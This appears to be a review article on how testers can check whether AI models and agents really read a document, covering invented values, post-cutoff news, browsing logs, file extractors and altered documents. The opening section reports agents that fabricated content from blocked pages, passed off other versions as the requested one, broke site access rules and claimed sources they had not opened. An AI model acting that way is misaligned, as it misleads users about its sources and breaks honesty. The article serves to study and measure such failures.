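| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 79.9% | 56.9% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 92.9% | 57.8% | 68.4% |
| MiniMax 3.1 Flash | 99.1% | 27.1% | 19.1% |
| Average of 13 models | 89.4% | 43.7% | 58.0% |

MiniMax would have ranked first of the 13 models on a test with only working links, but it did far worse than the other three models in the table when pages were blocked.

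These scores count other failures as well as fabrication. An agent also failed if it gave up when a copy was available, passed off another version as the requested one, broke a site's access rules or misidentified the barrier. Some of these failures are easy to reduce. When Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek the access rules and a checklist for its report, which included never claiming a source it had not opened, its rate of honest reports rose from 68.4 to 82.7 per cent.

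The instructions also told the agents that they were in a sandbox with fictional sites, so they may behave differently on the open web. A parallel set of 180 barriers recorded from real websites had an average success rate of 63.4 per cent. But the answers in that set are real facts, so a model may already know some of them.

Invented values can also show whether a model read a long text. For *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that generates biographies of fictional people by picking six attributes for each person and inserting them into templates. A model might have to search many similar biographies for the hobby of Andrew Xavier Jimenez, who collects radio-controlled models. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B failed when they had only the questions. With short texts of 2,000 tokens, almost all of the 18 models were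 nearly perfect on every task except a deliberately hard one, so the questions were answerable from the text.

In another task, Yang and colleagues removed the relevant fact from the text. A model got credit for a question only if it answered correctly when the fact was present and declined to answer when the fact was missing. This scoring penalises a model that makes up an answer whenever it can't find one.

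Finding an invented value still requires little understanding. Three of the models scored above 85 per cent on tasks that mainly required finding facts, but no model scored above 66.5 per cent on reasoning tasks, such as calculating the difference between two people's ages. The design also requires the tester to write or edit the source, so it can't directly test whether a model read an existing report.

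### Fresh documents

A tester who wants to use real documents can choose ones published after the model's training cutoff. The model can't have memorised them, but it may still know a lot about their subjects.

*OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) automates this design for news. Its program collects articles from the previous 24 hours, and GPT-4.1 writes multiple-choice questions about them and discards unclear ones. The set for 22 March 2025 had 2,350 questions with four options each. A set of this size costs about four dollars, so testers can afford a new one whenever a model's training data extends past the date of the old one.

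Without the articles, models scored between about 27 and 57 per cent, and guessing would give 25 per cent. The largest Llama model scored 57.2 per cent, or about 43 per cent after correcting for guessing. With the article, most models with more than three or four billion parameters reached 90 to 95 per cent.

Li and colleagues explain that many news stories continue for months, so a model can know the background to an article it hasn't read. One question asks what share of GDP Keir Starmer announced in February 2025 that Britain would spend on defence. British politicians had discussed a target of 2.5 per cent for several years, so the correct option is a good guess.

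Other questions ask about old facts. One, based on a new article, asks in which year Pope Francis had part of a lung removed, which was 1957. Human checkers rejected a similar question about the boxer George Foreman's date of birth. They found problems with 8 per cent of the questions they reviewed.

A recent publication date rules out memory of the article but not of the facts in it, so testers still need a no-document baseline and should discard the questions that models can already answer. A low score doesn't show that a model never received the text, because models with about one billion parameters scored only 55 to 60 per cent even with the article in the prompt.

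### Records of visited pages

A tester can check which pages a web-browsing agent opened. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 110 tasks in which agents research a topic online and produce a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. About two thirds of the tasks include this check, because an agent could fill in some of the content from memory.

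The checking program re-downloads the pages the agent visited. It checks, by exact matching or with a model as judge, whether the information in the finished work could have come from those pages. The agent can choose its own websites, since many sites may have the same fact.

A log of the pages an agent opened can reveal that it never opened a relevant one. But the log shows only that the agent opened a page, not that it used it. An agent could write down a population figure from memory and then open a page that contains the same figure. The order of events can help, since a figure the agent wrote before opening the page can't have come from that page.

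The checking program may also receive a different page from the one the agent received. If a site blocked the agent but not the program, the agent would pass without having had access to the text. Saving the text that the agent's tool returned would avoid this. Some products don't even provide a list of addresses. Perplexity's browser Comet, which did best in the benchmark, returns no browsing record, so Gill and colleagues had to check its visits by hand.

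A log is much stronger evidence that a source was read when the test also uses an invented value, as in *AgentHeal*. If the value appears on only one page and the agent opened that page before answering, reading the page is almost the only explanation for a correct answer.

Asking a model whether it read a source is a poor substitute for checking a log. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four open models a one-sentence document and a question, then asked whether the answer came from the document or the model's own knowledge. When the document was "The capital of France is Paris", the models answered "Paris" and named the document as the source. When the document was irrelevant, they gave the same answer and said it came from their own knowledge.

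The models' reports about the source of their answers look accurate, but the models already know the capital of France, so their answer to that question doesn't show whether they used the document. To find out what the reports depend on, Afendulev and colleagues edited the models' stored internal state after the answer and before the question about its source. Removing or replacing the stored document never changed the report. Copying in the stored state of the question and answer from a run with a different kind of document always changed the report to match that run.

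The models therefore relied on some trace of the earlier processing when they reported their source, rather than checking the document again. That trace could reflect that a relevant document was present, that the model used it, or both. The experiment doesn't establish how accurate such reports are in general, and its dialogues were all shorter than 300 tokens.

### The text that reaches the model

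A model that opened a file may not have received the text that a person sees. Chat assistants and agents usually convert Office files to plain text with a program called an extractor. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) compared the output of ten common extractors with what Word, Excel and PowerPoint display, and found 31 kinds of content where at least one extractor's output differed from the display. For 19 of these, at least one extractor included text that is hidden in the normal view, and for the other 12, at least one dropped visible text.

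The number a model receives can also differ from the one on screen. An Excel cell may store 1,000,000 but display it as $1,000 because the sheet shows amounts in thousands. Six of the seven spreadsheet extractors passed on the stored number. If a tester expects the displayed "$1,000", a model that accurately reports the 1,000,000 it received will seem not to have read the sheet.

Li then measured how common such features are in a sample of 2,229 real files, mostly from government sources:

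- Number formats that materially change the displayed value appear in 7 per cent of spreadsheets.
- Footers appear in 56 per cent of Word documents, and extractors that process only the main text drop them.
- Speaker notes appear in 71 per cent of presentations. Many extractors include them, although they don't appear in the slide show.

A test can misjudge whether a model read a document when the text the model received differs from what the tester saw. If the extractor dropped a footer, the model will fail a question about an invented value in it. If the model correctly reports a remark from the speaker notes, a tester who has seen only the slides would take it for a fabrication.

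Testers can solve this by saving the extracted text and checking that it contains the answer before they count a miss as a failure to read. This isn't always possible, because the companies behind chat assistants don't document how they extract text from uploaded files. An outside tester can at least put the key facts in ordinary body paragraphs.

### Altered documents

Another design is to pick a fact that the model can already state correctly without the source, change it in the source, and check whether the model's answer changes. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, and put a sentence with a false answer before each one. The table shows how often three of the models gave the false answer. The two rows on instructions come from a smaller test with 100 of the questions.

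| Situation | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The false sentence and the question | 99.1% | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| The same, after the model had given its own answer | 85.1% | 84.0% | 96.0% |
| Instruction to use only the document | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction to use its own knowledge | 7.6% | 6.1% | 11.8% |

If a model repeats an unusual false value that appears only in the document, it has almost certainly processed that part of the document. If it gives the original answer instead, that is much weaker evidence that it didn't process that part. The models in the last row were given the false sentence and mostly rejected it, as instructed. Testers should therefore give every model the same instruction to answer from the document.

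Well-known facts are harder to override. After giving its own answer, Claude accepted the false one for 95 per cent of the most obscure subjects but only 72 per cent of the most famous. Llama 4 Maverick accepted only 72 per cent of the false answers about famous subjects even when it had not answered first. Some of those answers were absurd: one sentence named an Assyrian king from around 1800 BCE as the father of the American senator Rand Paul. A model may read such a sentence and still reject it.

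The false fact should also fit the rest of the document. Jeripity Venkata compares two studies. In one, researchers swapped a single name in a passage, and models still gave the original answer about 47 per cent of the time. In the other, models followed fluently rewritten passages about 96 per cent of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to the swapped name clashing with the surrounding text, which seems plausible, although the two studies also used different models.

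Facts that change often are another poor choice. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports the unexpected finding that altered documents persuade models less about such facts than about facts that never change.

*LastingBench* (2025) uses altered documents to repair older tests that models may have memorised. Its method finds the passage that supports the answer, writes several versions that contradict what the model remembers, and keeps the one with the highest value of

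PPL(q) − PPL(q | c)

where PPL is perplexity, q is the question and c is the rewritten passage. This selects the passage that makes the question easiest to predict, and so presumably one that is still clearly about the same thing.

Changing a single fact creates a conflict with the model's memory. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) reduced this conflict by replacing all the names, dates and numbers at once. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and made ten fictitious versions of each. Rules kept the texts consistent, so if an article reports fourteen casualties, of whom nine were injured and five died, the new numbers must also add up. Each article has 12 questions, and most of the reasoning questions need a calculation, a comparison of dates or some other inference.

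Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered 95.67 per cent of the questions about the real articles and 92.30 per cent of those about the fictitious ones. All nine models did worse on the fictitious articles. When they got the fictitious version of a reasoning question wrong, they gave the real answer in only 1.0 to 3.2 per cent of cases. This is evidence against the explanation that they answered some questions about the real articles from memory, which should have made them repeat the real answer often.

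Tighidet and colleagues conclude that familiar names help a model reason about a text, even when it doesn't simply recall the answer. A drop in score after a document is changed therefore doesn't measure how much the model relied on memory. To detect recall, a tester has to look at the wrong answers. The high score on the fictitious articles is better evidence of reading, although some questions have the same answer in both versions and so don't provide such evidence.

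In three models, including Claude, accuracy fell as the share of replaced names and numbers rose to about half, then partly recovered as the rest were replaced. A test that mixes real and invented facts can therefore underestimate how well a model reads.

### Predicting first, then reading

A tester who can't alter the document can first find out what the model can predict. The following procedure is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published test.

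1. The tester writes 20 questions about facts in the document.
2. In one session, the model receives the title, address, byline and questions, but not the text. It has to answer every question, even if it is guessing, and gets 8 right.
3. In a new session, the model receives the full text and the same questions. It gets 15 right, including the 8 from before.
4. The tester grades only the 12 facts that the model failed to predict. It got 7 of them right.

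The overall score of 15 out of 20, or 75 per cent, is too high as a measure of reading because it includes 8 facts the model had already predicted. The model learned 7 of the other 12, or 58 per cent.

The sessions should be separate because a model that has already given an answer is more likely to repeat it. In the experiment with false sentences, answering first lowered the rate at which Claude followed the document by 14 percentage points. Neither session should have web access, because the model could find the facts online. Telling the model to guess keeps refusals from lowering the first score.

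Grading each fact separately also shows losses that the totals hide. Suppose the 15 correct answers to the customs questions included only 6 of the 8 predicted facts. The model would then have learned 9 of the other 12, or 75 per cent, but the headroom formula would still give 58 per cent.

Some of the 7 could still be luck. Running the first session several times, and counting a fact as predicted if the model gets it right even once, would remove most of the easy guesses. With only 12 questions, a result of 58 per cent is compatible with a true rate of about 32 to 81 per cent, so a real test would need many more facts or many documents.

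Reading the opening of a famous text may help a model recall later passages it couldn't recall from the title alone, so a newly correct answer may not come from reading the paragraph that contains it. Testing with new documents largely avoids this problem.

The main drawback of the procedure is that it removes the most important facts. For the Northfield article, the model would predict the council's decision and probably the role of the pandemic, leaving questions about Ruth Adeyemi, the date in July and the price of protective screens. A model could answer all of these correctly and still get the story wrong, or summarize the story well but omit the councillor's name. A tester should therefore report both the score on the 12 remaining facts, which is evidence of reading, and the score on all 20, which is closer to what a user cares about.

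A tester can still use a central fact in the test by altering it in a copy of the article. For example, the tester could change the reason for the delay from the cost of the screens to a shortage of staff throughout the copy, then give the model each version in a separate session. Both versions have the same address, so if the model's explanation consistently changes with the text, the model must have used the text.
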